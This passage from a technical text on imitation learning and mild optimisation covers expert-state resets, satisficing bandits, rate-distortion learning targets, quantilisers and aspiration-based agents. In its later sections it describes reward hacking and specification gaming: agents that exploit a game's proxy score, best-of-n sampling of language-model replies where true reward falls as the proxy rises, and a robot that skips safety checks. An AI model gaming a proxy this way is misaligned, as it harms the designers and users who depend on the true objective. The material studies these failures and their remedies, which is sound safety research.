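The second step of the game is a full reinforcement learning problem, and the learner has to solve it again each time the reward changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shows that in the worst case this takes a number of interactions proportional to |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. With two actions and 100 steps, that is about 10³⁰. Such a case arises when only one sequence of actions leads to a reward.

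Demonstrations make this *global search* unnecessary because they show which states a good policy visits. In *local search*, the learner starts training runs from the expert's states. It can work backwards from the last step, choosing an action at each step by trying out actions and then following the policy it has already learned for the later steps. The number of interactions is then polynomial in T.

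Trying actions out also lets the learner allow for mistakes it may make later. In one of Swamy and colleagues' examples, an agent moves along three rows and earns a reward for staying in the top two, while the expert always stays in the middle. The agent's second step goes down by mistake 10 percent of the time. Behaviour cloning goes straight on the first step and loses about 10 of the 100 available points. Local search moves up first, so the later mistake only takes it back to the middle row, where it still earns the reward.

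In the worst case, however, local search has the same T² growth as behaviour cloning. A method called FILTER therefore starts some runs from the expert's states and others from the normal starting point. It found strong policies faster than the standard game in four of five simulated tasks. In walking tasks, using expert states for half the starts worked better than using them for all, but the reverse was true in mazes, where finding the way is harder. FILTER requires putting the learner into a chosen state, which *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes is often impractical outside a simulator.

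### When local search is enough

FILTER's theory assumes that the learner can match the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues drop this assumption and first ask whether efficient imitation is still possible. In principle, a small number of demonstrations is enough, because a method that knows the transition probabilities can compare all pairs of policies and pick one whose occupancy is close to the expert's. But a million policies form about 500 billion pairs. No method is computationally efficient in every environment, because some environments require a number of queries proportional to the number of policies, even if the expert reports the value of every action.

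They therefore add a condition on the policy class. Let A(s, a) be the gain from taking action a once in state s and then following policy π, compared with following π throughout, under reward r. Averaging over the expert's states, the *policy completeness error* is

E[max over a of A(s, a)] − max over π′ in Π of E[A(s, π′(s))].

The first term is the gain available to someone who can choose any action in every state, and the second is the gain available to the best policy π′ in the learner's class Π. Because the reward changes during training, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take the largest difference over all policies and rewards in their classes and call it the *reward-agnostic policy completeness* error, ε_Π. This error can be small even if the learner never copies the expert's actions, as long as the learner has alternatives that are nearly as good.

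Their algorithm, GUITAR, plays the game with local search. With unlimited expert data, H steps per run, n rounds and a set 𝓡 of possible rewards, its shortfall is at most

H ε_Π + H² ε + H √(ln|𝓡| / n).

The proof has three steps.

1. The second player's method of updating the reward ensures that the average shortfall under the true reward exceeds the average under the rewards it chose by at most H √(ln|𝓡| / n).
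2. Under each chosen reward, the shortfall equals the sum of A(s, a) over the expert's H steps, where a is the expert's action. This is no more than the sum for the best action in each state.
3. At each step, at most ε_Π of that gain is out of the policy class's reach, and local search finds all but Hε of the rest. Adding over H steps gives the other two terms.

More interaction reduces the second term, and more rounds reduce the third. The first term remains, but it grows only linearly with H if ε_Π does not grow with H. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that the condition does not capture whether any policy can recover from a mistake such as falling off a cliff.

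### Starting from states the learner can reach

Practising in the states an expert visits can be a poor way to learn. For example, a humanoid may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never get that far by itself, and a robot arm may be able to bring a peg to a hole but lack the sense of touch to insert it.

In the warehouse, the expert's states are the fork, the walkway and the station. A robot that starts every run in one of these states never practises the middle of the longer route. If it gets lost whenever it tries that route from the fork, it will learn to prefer the walkway. The guarantee allows this because ε_Π is then at least 0.36, and 100 × 0.36 equals the 36 that the robot loses. Starting some runs on the longer route lets the robot learn to finish it, and the route then returns 70 instead of 54.

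GUITAR can therefore add starting states from offline data, such as recordings of unskilled operators driving the same robot. These recordings don't affect the reward, which still depends only on the expert. Their usefulness depends on how well they cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can play. The coverage coefficient C_B measures this, with 1 meaning perfect coverage. If that policy spends 6 percent of its time in a state that makes up only 2 percent of the recordings, C_B is at least 3.

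The theory supports adding data only under narrow conditions. With N expert steps, M offline steps and a constant C that depends on the policy and reward classes, the added data improve the bound if

C_B (1 + √(C/(N + M))) < 1 + √(C/N).

With C = 20, N = 50 and M = 5,000, C_B must be below about 1.5. With 100,000 steps of each kind, C_B must be below 1.005. The bound is therefore of little use when expert data are plentiful, so the argument for adding starts in those cases depends mainly on experiments.

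### Experiments with experts out of reach

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compared GUITAR with four baselines: behaviour cloning on expert data, behaviour cloning on expert and offline data, the game with normal starts, and FILTER with expert starts. The main tests used 100,000 expert steps, so the difficulty did not come from a shortage of demonstrations.

| What the learner could not match | GUITAR's starting states | Result |
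|---|---|---|
| A barrier blocked the expert's path through a maze, and the other path earned 0.9 instead of 1.0 (10 runs) | Best policy in the blocked maze | GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve the maze |
| Each attempt ended after 50 steps, before the second half of the maze (5 runs) | Expert's path up to the time limit | GUITAR learned faster than FILTER |
| Simulated humanoid and four-legged robots had different joint ranges and body parts up to 50 percent larger (5 runs) | Policy trained with the new body | GUITAR learned faster than with normal starts, and expert starts were impossible |

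In the blocked maze, the reward could depend only on the agent's horizontal position. A reward that also depended on the vertical position could have penalised the learner for taking the only open path.

The results show that good starting states help, but the states tested came from unusually good sources. In the first and third tests, the researchers had already trained a policy for the learner's own maze or body, and a designer with such a policy would have little need to imitate an expert.

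Another test used worse offline data, from an expert whose actions were replaced by random ones 5 or 25 percent of the time. The learner had as few as 50 expert steps and could not be reset, so a cloned policy first brought it to a starting state. The added data helped when the cloned policy was good, but made no observable difference for the humanoid, whose cloned policy was poor. The learner in this test had the same body as the expert, and no test combined poor offline data with an expert the learner could not match, although that combination is probably the most common in practice.

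Not every state that a good policy visits is a useful starting point for the learner. In a large maze, starting from states in recorded runs shorter than 500 steps worked as well as using all the recordings, but starting only from states in the longer runs failed.

### Smaller networks and missing sensors

If the learner's only limitation is a small network, querying the expert may be enough to overcome it. An expert may choose between equally good actions in a way that is hard to represent, even though the value of each action is simple. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) introduce OVI, which queries the expert along the learner's own runs and only has to represent the expert's values. They prove that no method can generally achieve this from recordings of the expert alone. When they shrank the learner's network below the expert's width of 64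 units, OVI outperformed behaviour cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, with the largest gains for the smallest networks.

OVI would not help the robot at the fork. The expert's value for stepping onto the walkway is 90 because the expert would also take the remaining steps.

When the learner lacks some of the expert's sensors, the designer can sometimes choose a more suitable expert. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that knew the exact state of a simulated walking robot, then trained learners to copy them using only recent camera images. As the researchers added noise to the motors, copying did worse relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. Experts trained with extra motor noise could be better to copy, even when the learner's own environment had less noise. An expert that sees everything never demonstrates how to gather information,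 so a learner that needs this skill cannot learn it by copying.

### Telling an unreachable expert from too few demonstrations

Before collecting more demonstrations, a designer can check whether the robot's error rate is approaching zero. Suppose the robot disagrees with the expert on 2 percent of new expert steps after 100 demonstrations, 1.25 percent after 200 and 0.875 percent after 400. If sampling error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, doubling the data halves it. The error that more demonstrations cannot remove is then 2 × 1.25 − 2 = 0.5 percent, and the last two figures give the same result.

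A floor can also come from poor training or from an expert who acts randomly. The designer can test for poor training by training longer or using a larger network, and for randomness by asking the expert several times about the same state. In a simulator, the designer can also test whether the missing sensor is the cause by giving the learner that sensor and checking whether the floor disappears.

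If the floor is close to zero, copying is probably enough, especially when runs are short and mistakes are easy to correct. Otherwise the designer needs to know how serious the remaining mistakes are, and finding out requires letting the learner act. When mistakes are dangerous, the learner should do this in a simulator. A learner that can stop safely can also hand over control when it is unsure, an approach that *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends to experts outside the learner's policy class.

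To decide where to start the search, it also helps to measure how often the learner reaches the expert's states from the normal start and how often it completes the task after starting from them. The robot reaches the middle of the walkway 77 percent of the time, and from there it gets across 77 percent of the time. If neither figure improves with practice, runs that start on the walkway are mostly wasted, and the designer should look for recordings of other routes by a robot with the same camera.

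## Aiming for less than the best possible policy

A learner that cannot match an expert has to aim lower. A designer may also choose to aim lower, either because the best policy would take too long to find or because the designer does not trust the score that defines it. For example, a visitor with a weekend in a city with 1,000 restaurants should settle for a good one, because finding the best would take years. The visitor could instead pick the restaurant with the highest online rating, but some owners buy reviews, so the very highest rating may be a bad sign.

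Long learning times and wrong rewards need different remedies. A method that shortens learning still relies on the given reward, so if that reward is wrong, the method will reach the wrong policy sooner.

### Stopping at a good enough action

Herbert Simon gave the name *satisficing* to choosing an option that meets an *aspiration level*, instead of searching for the best one. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study it in a *bandit problem*, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards, and no choice affects what happens later. Their learner gives each action the score

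n × (m − R),

where n is the number of times it has tried the action, m is the action's average reward so far and R is the aspiration level. It then picks the action with the highest score.

Suppose the learner has tried action 1 seven times, with an average reward of 0.4, and action 2 twice, with an average reward of 0.6. If R is 0.7, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so it tries action 2, which it knows less about. If R is 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so it stays with action 1, which has the lower average but has been tried more often.

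If at least one action's true average exceeds R, the learner eventually picks only such actions. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also show, partly by approximation, that if R lies halfway between the best and second-best averages, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs. Without the prior knowledge needed to set R there, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

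If no action reaches R, the learner never settles on one. Every score is then negative, and trying an action again usually lowers its score further, so the learner keeps switching. In the long run it picks each action in proportion to 1/(R − m). With true averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and an aspiration level of 0.9, it picks the worse action 37.5 percent of the time. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, explain this by showing that the rule treats R as its initial estimate for every action. When the learner neglects an action, the estimate drifts back towards R, and the action looks promising again. In their simulations, adjusting the aspiration level based on the evidence reduced regret.

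A learner can calculate how far its rewards fall short of R. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) calls this shortfall *subjective regret*. The learner cannot calculate its actual regret, because it does not know the best action's average reward. If subjective regret keeps growing at a steady rate, the designer has reason to suspect that R is unattainable.

### Choosing a target that needs less information

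A fixed aspiration level does not account for how hard each action is to find. Suppose a robot can take each parcel to any of 1,001 docking stations. It knows that station 0 earns 0.9 per parcel. One of the other 1,000 stations earns 1 and the rest earn 0, but the robot does not know which one earns 1.

Thompson sampling, which acts optimally for a world drawn at random from the robot's current beliefs, would try one unknown station after another. On average it would fail about 500 times and lose 500 points before finding the best one. Station 0 loses only 0.1 points per parcel, so it is the better choice unless the robot will deliver more than about 5,000 parcels.

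The robot's *learning target* is what it gathers information about. The target could be the best station or "a station that earns at least 0.9". *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) lets the learner choose its own target, using Shannon's *rate-distortion theory*. The theory gives the fewest bits needed to store something, such as a photograph, if the copy may differ from the original by a certain amount. Here the environment takes the place of the photograph, and the permitted difference is a loss of reward.

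Let E be the unknown environment and let Ã be a target action, which may depend on E. The *rate* is the mutual information I(Ã; E), the number of bits about the environment that the learner needs to identify the target. The *distortion* d measures how far the target falls short of the best action. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(Ã; E) over all targets with E[d(Ã, E)] ≤ D,

where the E before the square brackets denotes an average. R(D) is therefore the smallest number of bits that keeps the expected shortfall to D or less.

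If each of 1,000 stations is equally likely to be the best, identifying the best one takes log₂ 1,000 bits of information, or about 10. Always choosing station 0 takes no information but falls short of the best station by 0.1. A target that is the best station half the time and station 0 otherwise takes about 5 bits and falls short by 0.05 on average.

### How the algorithm picks a target

Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm, Blahut-Arimoto Satisficing Thompson Sampling (BLASTS), uses the *squared* shortfall as its distortion. The designer does not set D directly but chooses a number β, and the learner looks for the target that minimises

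I(Ã; E) + β × (expected squared shortfall).

A larger β gives lost reward more weight relative to the effort of learning. At each decision, the algorithm does the following.

1. Draw a sample of possible environments from the learner's current beliefs.
2. Calculate the squared shortfall d(a, e) of every action a in every sampled environment e.
3. Start with all actions equally likely in every environment, then alternate two updates. The first averages the probabilities over the environments, to give q(a). The second sets p(a|e) in proportion to q(a) × 2^(−β d(a, e)). This is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which information theorists developed in 1972.
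4. Pick one of the sampled environments at random, and draw an action from its probabilities p(a|e).
5. Observe the reward and update the beliefs.

The factor q(a) favours actions that are acceptable in many environments, because the learner can choose them without knowing which environment it is in. In the example, station 0 has a squared shortfall of 0.01 everywhere. With β = 500, the second update multiplies its weight by 2⁻⁵, or 1/32, while the best station keeps its full weight. But there are 1,000 candidates for the best station, so averaging divides the weight of each by 1,000. If the sample covers all 1,000 worlds equally, the probability that the robot chooses station 0 is 3 percent in the first round, then 49, 97 and 99.9 percent in the next three.

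The choice switches at a β of about 1,000. Above that, the penalty for station 0 exceeds the 10 bits needed to find the best station, so the robot searches for the best one. The target can also change as the robot learns more. If a manager says that the best station is one of eight, finding it takes only 3 bits, so a robot with β = 500 starts to look for it.

For a run of T decisions, Arumugam and Van Roy's analysis sets β in proportion to T, so a learner with more time ahead should learn more. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a related bound for a fixed limit D and a set of |A| actions:

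expected regret ≤ √(2|A| R(D) T) + 2T√D.

The first term covers what the learner loses while learning the target, and the second covers what it loses by aiming for that target. Over 1,000 parcels, aiming for station 0 gives a bound of 200, while the actual loss is 100. Aiming for the best station gives a bound of more than 3,500, although the robot can lose at most 1,000. The bound is loose in both cases, but it is lower for station 0, which is the better target for a short run.

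### Experiments, and problems beyond bandits

Arumugam and Van Roy tested BLASTS on bandits with up to 250 actions, whose average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. With β close to 0, the algorithm chose actions almost at random, because no loss of reward mattered. With a very large β, it behaved like Thompson sampling. With many values in between, it settled on a good action sooner than it could have found the best one.

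With some values of β, the learner even found the best action faster than Thompson sampling. Arumugam and Van Roy suggest that this happens when the permitted distortion is smaller than the squared gap between the best and second-best actions. Only the best action is then acceptable in the end, but the learner wastes less effort finding it. Letting β vary with what the learner already knew helped considerably when rewards were 0 or 1, but only slightly when they were normally distributed.

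In bandit problems, an action affects only the next reward. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) defines learning targets for any sequential problem, including Markov decision processes. Learning a target must require only a feasible amount of information, and aiming for it must sacrifice only a limited amount of return. A phone learning Go using only its own hardware, for example, might have to settle for a small fraction of the best possible performance. The article's algorithm, which also chooses actions for the information they bring, is again for bandits. In a Markov decision process, calculating the shortfalls would require solving a planning problem for each sampled environment. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to problems that need neural networks.

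### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Even when learning is easy, the designer may not trust the reward. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed the *quantiliser* for such cases. It takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those of a human operator, ranks the actions by the proxy reward, and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the operator, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an optimiser restricted to actions that the operator might take.

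The warehouse robot from earlier has a reward model that gives 4 for shoving a shelf, instead of −5. One recorded step in 1,000 is a shove, and the rest are split evenly between careful steps, worth 2, and fast ones, worth 3. The table shows what happens on the rubber mats, with γ = 0.9, if the robot samples its steps from the top fraction q of the recorded steps.

| q | Steps that are shoves | Proxy return | True return |
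|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 30.1 | 29.2 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 40.0 | −50.0 |

Moderate values of q improve on the operator and come close to the best possible true return of 30. Mild selection gives the robot most of the benefit, and stronger selection mainly makes it shove more.

The general guarantee has a short proof. Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be its hidden cost, which the proxy leaves out. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. It therefore takes each action with probability Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q, and

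Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a) c(a).

If the operator's actions have an expected hidden cost of 0.02, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has an expected hidden cost of at most 0.2, even if the designer does not know which actions carry the cost. The quantiliser reaches this bound if all the costly actions lie in the top tenth, as the shoves do in the table.

The guarantee also helps to choose q. Suppose the operator's plans have proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, so the true score is at least

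1 − q/2 − 0.02/q.

The guaranteed value is highest at q = 0.2, at 0.8, compared with 0.48 for imitation. At q = 0.01 it is −1.005, so the guarantee no longer rules out a loss for the designer.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilising is optimal among strategies that limit the cost in this way. A strategy that always takes one rare action has no useful limit on its cost, because that action could carry all the hidden cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the same problem affects methods that add a bonus for resembling the demonstrations but then choose a single best action.

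### Hidden benefits and mixed experiments

The proof assumes that hidden effects are never good. Suppose nine-tenths of the operator's plans have a hidden benefit of 0.1, and the top-scoring tenth has a hidden cost of 1.1. The average hidden cost is still 0.02, because the benefits of the ordinary plans offset most of the cost of the top ones, but a quantiliser with q = 0.1 now incurs a cost of 1.1 instead of 0.2.

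Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits of limited size and shows that it fails when their size is unlimited. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has a guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

The essay *when to use quantilization* describes the conditions under which the original assumption is realistic. The task must be one where doing moderately better than a person is enough. The person must have put everything important into either the reward or the demonstrations, and the system must not reduce the chance of enormous benefits that nobody measured. The proxy must distinguish good actions from ordinary ones well enough to make it worth doing more than imitating. The essay does not establish whether important tasks meet these conditions.

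Carey's experiments used recordings of humans performing three simulated tasks. In the pinball task, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward was the score minus a penalty for doing this. In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximise the proxy exploited it and earned a low true reward. The quantilisers did better than this agent, but somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of the tasks, including pinball, the only task the guarantee covers. In the third task, which involved a hopping robot, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation.

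One possible reason is a shortage of data. These quantilisers learned by copying the top-scoring recordings, and the top tenth of 380 pinball recordings is only 38. The guarantee applies to an exact quantiliser, not to a network that has learned to approximate one.

### Choosing the trusted distribution

The bound is a multiple of the trusted distribution's own cost, so it is useful only if that cost is small. For a chatbot, a natural choice of trusted distribution is the distribution of replies before further optimisation. A common method, *best-of-n*, draws n replies from it and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A reply can be returned only if it is drawn, so its probability rises at most n-fold, and n replaces 1/q in the bound.

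*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that under best-of-n, which samples n replies and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, the true reward eventually fell as n grew. One remedy is to hedge by sometimes returning a lower-scoring reply. In a synthetic test, the proxy was wrong only about the top-scoring 5 percent of 60,000 replies, yet the best hedge still earned about 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50.

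Mild optimisation gives little protection if the proxy is badly wrong about common actions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which the original distribution has a true reward of 0.31. One method, although restricted to a limited family of policies, still ended with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04. A designer should therefore check a sample of the trusted actions for hidden costs before deciding how far to optimise.

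### Repeated decisions

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers also do badly in repeated games. Suppose an operator skips each of three safety checks 10 percent of the time, independently, and an accident happens only if all three are skipped. Accidents then happen on one shift in 1,000. Skipping a check saves time, so it scores well on the proxy. A robot that quantilises each decision separately with q = 0.1 therefore skips every check on every shift, which makes an accident certain.

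The robot could instead rank whole shifts and sample from the top tenth. The accident risk would then be at most one in 100. But this requires a distribution over complete plans, and a long task has so many possible plans that recordings cover only a tiny share of them.

When the hidden cost is a sum of costs for individual steps, the designer can limit occupancies instead. The new policy's occupancy of each pair of state and action must be at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy:

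η_new(s, a) ≤ η_trusted(s, a)/q.

Multiplying each pair's limit by its hidden cost and summing over all pairs shows that the total cost rises by at most a factor of 1/q. The limits are linear, so a linear programme can find the policy with the highest proxy return among those that satisfy them. This method does not help with the three checks unless the state includes the number of checks the robot has already skipped.

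### Random choice under corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues apply a similar idea to the corrupted rewards discussed earlier, where the observed reward is false in a few states. Their simplest agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. It needs no human demonstrations because it treats all the states that meet this threshold alike.

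Suppose at most a share c of all states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so that at least a share 1 − δ of states pass the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most c/(1 − δ), and any other state that passes has a true reward of at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − c/(1 − δ)).

Setting δ = 1 − √c makes this as large as possible, (1 − √c)². If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and the maximum reward is 1, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

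Randomness helps because an optimiser selects the highest scores, where a false maximum does the most damage. It would not help if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

The benefit of randomising also depends on what the agent randomises over. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a single action leads to a good, uncorrupted state, and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher score. An agent that picks an action at random nearly always reaches the corrupt state, whereas one that picks between the two states at random avoids it half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies has the same problem, since most of them may get their reward from one corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general version that samples policies according to how many separate states supply their reward, but they consider it impractical to run.

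### Aiming for a range of outcomes

A quantiliser still favours actions with higher scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does not. The user sets an acceptable range, called the *aspiration*, for the expected totals of one or more measures, and the agent keeps those totals within it. For example, a shopper might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

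The agent needs a model of the environment, and no state may occur twice in a run. It works backwards from the end to calculate which expected totals it can still reach from each state. With one measure, these totals form an interval from the lowest achievable to the highest.

Suppose a robot should deliver between 11 and 13 parcels a day on average. The goods lift works on half of all days, and each morning the robot finds out whether it is working. With the lift, the robot delivers 8 parcels a day working slowly and 20 working fast, compared with 4 and 8 without it. Before the robot knows whether the lift is working, it can achieve averages from 6 to 14.

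1. The midpoint of the aspiration is 12, three-quarters of the way from 6 to 14.
2. The robot keeps this relative position in whichever state it reaches. Three-quarters of the way from 8 to 20 is 17, and three-quarters of the way from 4 to 8 is 7. These average 12.
3. It keeps the tolerance of 1 on either side, if there is room. The new aspirations are 16 to 18 with the lift and 6 to 8 without it. Any choices within these ranges give an overall average between 11 and 13.
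4. It mixes two actions to hit the new aspiration. With the lift, it can work fast three-quarters of the time and slowly otherwise, which gives 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 8 = 17.

If slow work is safer, the tolerance lets the robot choose it on up to a third of the days with a lift, which lowers that average to 16. In general, the agent first picks any action, for example a safe one, and then gives it the highest probability that a counteracting action can balance.

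Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for this choice, such as staying close to a default policy or avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against fully optimising these criteria, since that could bring back the extreme behaviour that the aspiration was meant to prevent.

With two measures, the intervals become triangles whose corners are the expected totals of three reference policies. With d measures, the agent needs d + 1 policies. Once it has them, the work at each step grows only polynomially with d. Dima and colleagues do not prove a limit on the time needed to find these policies, but the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d in their numerical tests.

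The guarantee covers only averages. In the example, the robot delivers 4, 8 or 20 parcels and never a number between 11 and 13. A user who cares about each day's total should choose actions that also reduce the variance, which Dima and colleagues include among their criteria.

### How this differs from satisficing

A satisficer accepts any result above its threshold, including the maximum, but it can acquire an upper limit when its aspiration is rescaled to a new situation. Suppose the user of the delivery robot asks for at least 12 parcels on average. The highest achievable average is 14, so the aspiration runs from 12 to 14. Its midpoint, 13, is seven-eighths of the way along the achievable range. On days with a lift, the same relative position is 18.5 parcels, so with the same tolerance the new aspiration is 17.5 to 19.5. The robot is then not allowed to work fast on every such day, because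 it would average 20.

A standard objection to satisficing is that maximising is often an excellent way to satisfice. A satisficer could even build a separate maximiser to do the task. MIRI replies that this is not necessarily a good way to *quantilise*. If an operator would hand the task to such a system once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000. The reply fails if operators already routinely delegate to powerful software, because delegation is then common in the trusted distribution.

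An aspiration with an upper limit rules out maximising the measured total, but not extreme ways of reaching a moderate total. The delivery robot could average 12 parcels while blocking every other robot's path. The aspiration doesn't forbid this, although it doesn't reward it either, because greater certainty of reaching 12 doesn't count. To prevent it, the user has to add a measure of obstruction or rely on the choice of safe actions.

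### What a lower target costs, and who sets it

Aiming lower can reduce performance without any benefit. If the proxy reward is accurate, a quantiliser gives up return, and the delivery robot leaves behind parcels it could have delivered. The size of the loss depends on why the designer aimed lower. A learner short of time may lose nothing. For example, using station 0 earns more over 1,000 parcels than searching for the best station would. If the designer distrusts the reward, a lower proxy return is not necessarily a loss. In the shelf example, raising q from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers the proxy return from 40 to 30.1 but raises the true return from −50 to 29.2.

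The designer also has to choose the threshold. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest basing it on a need or some knowledge of the environment. For example, an animal that must find food every other day should look for a feeding ground where it succeeds at least half the time. For BLASTS, the number of remaining decisions gives a starting point for β. For a quantiliser, the designer can estimate the trusted distribution's hidden cost by carefully auditing sampled actions. These figures are all approximate, and an audit can miss a rare, very large cost.

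Letting the learner adjust its own threshold avoids some of this work, and Shinriki and colleagues' results support doing so when the initial threshold is unattainable. But if the threshold rises whenever the learner meets it, the threshold approaches the best achievable score and the learner becomes an optimiser again. That does no harm if the only problem was the effort learning takes, but if the designer distrusts the reward, the learner should not be able to raise its own threshold based on its proxy score.
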